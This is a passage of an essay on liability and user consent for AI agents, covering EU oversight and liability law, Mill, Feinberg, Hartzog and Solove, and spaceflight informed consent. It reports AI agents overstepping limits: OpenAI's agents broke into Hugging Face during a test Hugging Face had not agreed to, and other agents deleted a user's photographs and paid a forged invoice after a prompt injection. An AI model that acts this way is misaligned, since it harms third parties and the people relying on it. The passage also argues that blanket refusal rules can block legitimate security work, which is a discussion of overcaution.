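A prompt that people approve by reflex would probably not meet Article 14's standard. Regulators could cite the word "effectively" to ask for evidence such as a catch rate, although Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate. A provider could adapt Anthropic's swapped-prompt test to produce this evidence. The duty will achieve much less if regulators accept a training course and a stop button as sufficient.

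Most of the agents people use at home, such as an assistant that tidies the files on a laptop, won't be covered because they aren't in the high-risk category. That category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, exams and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts.

The EU has also postponed these duties. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how a package of amendments cut back the Act and delayed a core part of it. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The delay also affects liability, because breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective, and claimants can't use that presumption for Article 14 until the article applies.

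### Cost, small developers and slower releases

Many people in politics and business think these duties will do more harm than good. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for it to be revived. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. In the United States, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that lawsuits like *Garcia* will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but also that they may eventually fail.

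The new European directive hasn't begun to apply, so there is no direct evidence yet of what it costs. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance. For older products, a 1993 study of American manufacturers by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs generally went with more research into new products. The relationship reversed only when the costs were very high. Companies may have been spending the research money on making their products safer.

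Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a less encouraging effect in a 2022 study of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply after suppliers of the plastics used in them faced a much greater risk of being sued. The suppliers could stop selling to implant makers and lose little business, but the implant makers had few alternatives. Something similar could happen in AI if the companies that sell access to large models refuse to serve small developers working on health or finance.

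A rare large claim can also ruin a small developer. Suppose one user in 2,000 suffers a €600 loss each year. Compensating those users costs a company an average of 30 cents per user, whether it has 10 million users or 2,000. A single injury claim for €2 million would cost the large company another 20 cents per user, but the small one €1,000 per user. The small company needs insurance, and nobody knows yet how easy that will be to get.

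The directive gives small companies limited help. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can also agree not to recover its losses from that company if the software is defective. But this protects the small company only from the manufacturer, and an injured person can still sue it directly. That seems right, because losing its photographs harms a family just as much when the company that deleted them is small.

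Companies sometimes hold products back from Europe because of its laws. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in the spring of 2025, about five months after American ones. Apple blamed a competition law, so that delay isn't evidence about the effects of liability law. The product liability directive doesn't require approval before a release, and a company isn't liable merely because it later sells a better version. A company might still delay a risky agent until it has added a trash folder, and for some products that delay would be worthwhile.

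The directive's critics on the left also have a point, because the directive doesn't cover some of the harm that AI has recently caused. A company can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may protect it when a model does damage during testing. Only natural persons can claim, so a business can't use the directive when an agent breaks into its systems. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. He did so after OpenAI's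 agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in which Hugging Face had never agreed to take part.

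## The case for leaving some risks to the user

A duty that nobody can waive protects people who agree to things carelessly, but it also overrides people who understand a risk and want to take it. Philosophers call it paternalism to restrict a person's choices for her own good, and many people object to it even when it works.

### The liberty argument

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that her own good isn't a sufficient reason. Others may warn her, argue with her or plead with her, but she decides.

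A security researcher might ask an AI model to attack a copy of her company's website running on a spare laptop with no network connection. If the attack goes badly wrong, she spends ten minutes reinstalling the copy. A rule that makes the model refuse all such requests prevents no harm here and may keep her from finding a weakness before a criminal does. The AI company that wrote the rule can't see her laptop, so it has to treat her like everyone else who types the same words.

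Users know what the work is worth to them and how much a mistake would harm them, and both vary a lot between people. A man who can't use his hands may sensibly let an agent control his whole computer, though a cautious designer might forbid that for everyone.

The argument applies to matters of taste as well as danger. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, citing a principle to "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI later postponed the feature.

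Mill was writing about force and social pressure, and a company that declines to offer a feature doesn't force anyone to do anything. His argument is therefore strongest against legal bans and weaker against a company's own limits, at least while users can go elsewhere.

Mill also allowed an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A user clicking through her fortieth approval prompt of the afternoon seems fairly close to being too absorbed to think properly.

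In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that others may protect a person from a choice that isn't voluntary enough to count as hers. The graver or harder to reverse the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. On this view, if a woman deletes her only copy of her photographs, keeping them in a trash folder doesn't insult her, because she never chose to lose them. Refusing to let her delete them after she insisted could insult her by overriding her choice.

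### Hartzog's case against relying on consent

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thinks lawmakers should mostly stop relying on users to protect themselves. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), he predicts that AI companies will take all the data, attention and labour they can, and that people will get used to it. The "lie" of the title is that companies will do this for our benefit.

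He thinks consent makes both problems worse. A company can condition or manipulate people into agreeing, and each agreement then gives it a legal and moral excuse. Disclosure has the same defect if people are too numb to act on it. He also doubts that individuals can foresee the harms, since "we're just not built for complex threat modeling when standing at the cash register".

Hartzog wants rules that protect people "no matter what they choose", of four kinds:

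- Duties of loyalty and care would forbid companies to act against the interests of people who trust them, or to create unreasonable risks.
- Design rules would hold companies responsible for what their tools make easy, including tools that help others deceive people.
- Defaults would favour safety. For some systems, a developer would need a licence or would have to justify the product before releasing it.
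- "Data dead ends" would ban some practices outright, such as emotion recognition, social scoring and fully automated firing.

He admits the essay may seem unbalanced and says AI "has enough boosters". He also writes mainly about personal information, where a company profits from taking too much. OpenAI gains nothing when an agent deletes somebody's photographs, so greed doesn't explain that kind of accident well, and a duty of care fits it better than a duty of loyalty. But his point about conditioning applies directly to a user who has learned to click "Allow".

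Mill could accept much of this programme, because a default leaves people free to change it. Most of the practices Hartzog would ban are things that employers, governments and police do to other people, so the harm principle doesn't protect them. The conflict is over loyalty to a user's "best interests" when she disagrees about what those are. A regulator might reasonably think that full control of a computer is too risky for the typical customer, and the man who can't use his hands would lose out as a result.

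### Solove's limited licence

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, is nearly as pessimistic about consent but wants to keep it. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, since even experts can't fully predict what an algorithm will do with the data. But people often decide badly about other things too. If the law overrode every choice made with poor information or under some influence, it would leave them very few choices. Some people do want to trade their data for a discount.

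Solove's answer is to let weak consent authorise only a little. Instead of treating "yes" as a switch that makes everything permissible, the law would treat it as a restricted licence that a court or regulator could later find invalid. The company would owe four duties:

1. It must ask in a way that suits the risk. A notice might do for something minor, while a serious risk calls for measures that slow people down.
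2. It must not defeat people's reasonable expectations. If they wouldn't expect it to train AI on their data, adding a sentence to the privacy policy wouldn't be enough.
3. It must put their interests before its own.
4. It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

He worries that stronger-looking consent can backfire, and he wants companies to remain nervous about whether they have permission. A company that has recorded a clear "I accept" may feel entitled to do more with the data than one that knows its permission is doubtful, even if users clicked only to get rid of a banner.

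A broad permission is also a poor guide to what someone wants. US law once required a person's consent each time a company disclosed which video she had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and in 2012 Congress allowed one agreement to cover two years of viewing. Solove cites the legal scholar William McGeveran's objection that people who agree once may not think about the particular films they would rather keep private. Similarly, someone who chooses "Always allow" for an AI agent may not think about the particular actions they would rather refuse.

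Solove argues that a risk can be bad for someone without being unreasonable, and playing the lottery is an example. This is a reply to the objection that if consent counts only when the deal is good for people, regulators seem to make the decision and the user's agreement adds nothing. The law removes dangers that serve no purpose, so a person can't consent to a shop selling her dangerously flammable products, but it lets her choose among other risks, such as becoming a firefighter.

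Solove's argument seems right, though it leaves regulators to decide which dangers serve a purpose. Companies would want clear rules in advance, but Solove prefers to decide case by case. A small developer might find that uncertainty harder to deal with than a strict rule. Solove also limits his argument to privacy, because consent works differently elsewhere. The idea of a limited licence still suits AI agents well, since software can enforce the limits.

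### Paying passengers in space

The United States already relies on consent for one very dangerous product, commercial spaceflight. Since 2004 Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most safety rules to protect the people on board. The restriction was supposed to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, and it now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). Until then, the FAA can restrict a design or practice only after it has caused a serious or fatal injury or a high risk of one.

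Spaceflight passengers fly on informed consent instead. eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006) requires the company, before it takes their money or agrees to fly them, to describe in writing every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, in terms a layperson can follow. The company must also state that there are unknown hazards and that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe, and give the safety record of both human spaceflight in general and its own vehicle. Before the flight, passengers can ask questions aloud, and they sign a consent form that names the vehicle. They also train for emergencies such as fire and loss of cabin pressure.

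Draft guidance in the FAA's *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* also requires the company to give the briefing itself and bars anyone under 18 from consenting.

A space tourist's consent is much more credible than a click on "I agree". Few people fly to space, and each has time to think about this one decision. Passengers know that rockets can explode. Someone who has paid $450,000 (Virgin Galactic's price in 2021) and practised escaping from a burning cabin probably hasn't agreed by reflex. Anyone who refuses misses the trip but doesn't lose anything they depend on.

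A space tourist's consent covers only the tourist, so the FAA still protects people on the ground and in other aircraft. *Do space tourists really understand the risk they're taking?* (Pultarova, 2021) describes how the FAA grounded Virgin Galactic after a July 2021 flight left its approved airspace. The company's founder, Richard Branson, was aboard, but he couldn't consent to the danger on behalf of passengers in a nearby airliner.

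Spaceflight passengers may not know how much danger they are accepting. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counted 36 commercial suborbital launches with people aboard and one catastrophic failure, a 2014 test flight that killed a pilot. No paying passenger had died by November 2026. The observed failure rate is 2.8%, but with a single failure the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 14%. Even an honest operator can't tell passengers whether their chance of disaster is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten.

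Critics say the briefings also leave out things the companies do know. Douglas Ligor, a researcher at the think tank RAND, points out in Salon's *Space is becoming more commercialized. Can regulations keep up?* (2024) that companies treat their safety measures as proprietary and needn't share the details even with the FAA. Procido LLP, a law firm, complains in *FAA's informed consent rules leave space tourists flying blind* that the FAA requires disclosure only at a "general system level" and that passengers learn too little about long-term health effects.

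Tommaso Sgobba, a former head of flight safety at the European Space Agency, wants independent review. He told Pultarova that SpaceX had replaced a docking port with a glass dome for a private flight, and asked who outside the project had checked the change. A passenger can't check such a change herself, even after a long briefing.

Karina Drees, then president of the industry's trade association, defended the system as a matter of free choice and compared it to skydiving, scuba diving and elective surgery. Surgery is a poor comparison, because a patient who consents to an operation still gets a licensed surgeon. Her better argument was that companies were building very different vehicles, and a rule written around one design could have kept the others off the market.

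That argument weakens with time. RAND advised in 2023 that the restriction should lapse, and the FAA said it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. An industry panel disagreed in April 2025, finding no urgent need for one. In *Suborbital Spaceflight Regulation*, Antonaros and Curran count twenty recommended standards that no company has to follow. Rules also take years to write, so passengers may be relying on consent well after January 2028.

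The loss of the *Titan* submersible, which imploded in June 2023 and killed all five people aboard, shows that even a frank warning can be incomplete. *Space tourism companies might learn a lesson from the Titan sub disaster* compares the submersible to space tourism because nobody independent had certified it and its maker's chief executive dismissed critics as enemies of innovation. The passengers had signed waivers that mentioned death, but agreeing to a dangerous dive is very different from agreeing to dive in a damaged vessel, and the US Coast Guard later concluded that the company had failed to act on signs of hull damage from the previous year.

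### When agreement is a good reason

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a user's agreement is a good reason to allow a risk under four conditions:

1. The risk falls on her. Mill's argument gives her authority over her own interests and nobody else's.
2. She can undo the harm, or she understands it well. Feinberg would demand a more fully voluntary choice when the harm is permanent, and Solove treats the right to withdraw as a backstop for doubtful consent, though Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing a person's data from a trained model may require retraining it.
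3. The company rarely asks. Solove thinks that asking about everything makes people take consent less seriously when it matters.
4. She can refuse without losing the service. Otherwise her agreement may show only that she needed the product.

The first condition is the strictest. The other three are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. Space passengers, for example, can't fly without accepting the danger, but spaceflight is unavoidably dangerous and nobody needs to do it. The fourth condition matters more when a company ties an avoidable risk to something people rely on, such as an email service that works only if users let an agent read everything.

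Even when a risk meets all four conditions, the company should remove it if it can do so with something as simple as a trash folder.

### Four cases

The conditions give different answers for different things that people ask of AI:

| | Falls on the user | Can be undone or is well understood | Asked about rarely | Can be refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing her own files | Yes | Yes, with backups | Yes, with one permission per folder | Yes |
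| Sending money | Mostly | With a spending limit | Yes, if only for new recipients | Yes |
| Connecting a shared inbox | No | No | Yes | Usually |
| Removing safeguards on dangerous knowledge | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Editing files is the easiest case. A novelist who saves every draft in version control might lose an afternoon's work if an agent ruins a chapter. She can judge that risk better than any company, and if she wants the agent to work all night without asking for approval, it should. If she says no, it can still suggest changes for her to make. Her consent is a weaker reason to let the agent edit freely if she has no backup, and it isn't enough if the folder also holds the only copy of her co-author's work.

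Money is harder to get back, especially after a bank transfer to a fraudster. But a spending limit can make a risk that hardly anyone understands clear to nearly everyone. A user who allows an agent $200 a month can lose at most $2,400 in a year. She can decide whether the convenience is worth that risk without knowing what a prompt injection is. The same limit would have blocked the $4,000 payment on the forged invoice.

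A user's agreement to let an AI agent make unlimited payments deserves much less weight, because she would have to guess both how often the agent will fail and how badly. A sensible product might let her set a spending limit and ask again only before the agent exceeds it or pays someone new. If she refuses to authorize payments, the agent can still fill the shopping basket and leave the payment to her.

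Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club wants to connect an agent to an inbox she shares with three other committee members. She can ask the committee, but the 200 families who have written to the club haven't agreed, just as the 600 people with messages in one woman's inbox hadn't.

The agent should still need the committee's permission to access the inbox, but that permission isn't enough to make the connection safe. Under Solove's limited licence, the agent could sort messages and draft replies, while the software prevents it from forwarding anything or writing to new addresses. The families would then depend on those limits instead of the treasurer's attention.

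Requests for fewer safeguards on what a model will say can differ in who bears the risk. An adult who wants explicit fiction or a blunt answer about the drugs she already takes is mostly risking her own welfare, so the liberty argument gives her a strong claim. Someone who wants help making a virus more contagious is asking to put everyone else at risk, so his own consent is irrelevant, even if it is informed and sincere.

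The security researcher is an intermediate case. Her work is harmless if the laptop really is disconnected, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a test. Her justification for access depends on how she will use the capability, so a company has reason to verify her work and precautions first.

Mill considered a similar problem in the sale of poisons, which people bought for innocent purposes as well as for murder. He didn't want to ban them or require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would burden honest buyers. He suggested that the seller record the buyer's name and address, the amount, and the stated purpose. A register like this deters poisoners because they expect the police to trace them. It would do much less to stop someone who didn't mind being caught, and tracing someone who had released an engineered virus would not contain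 it.
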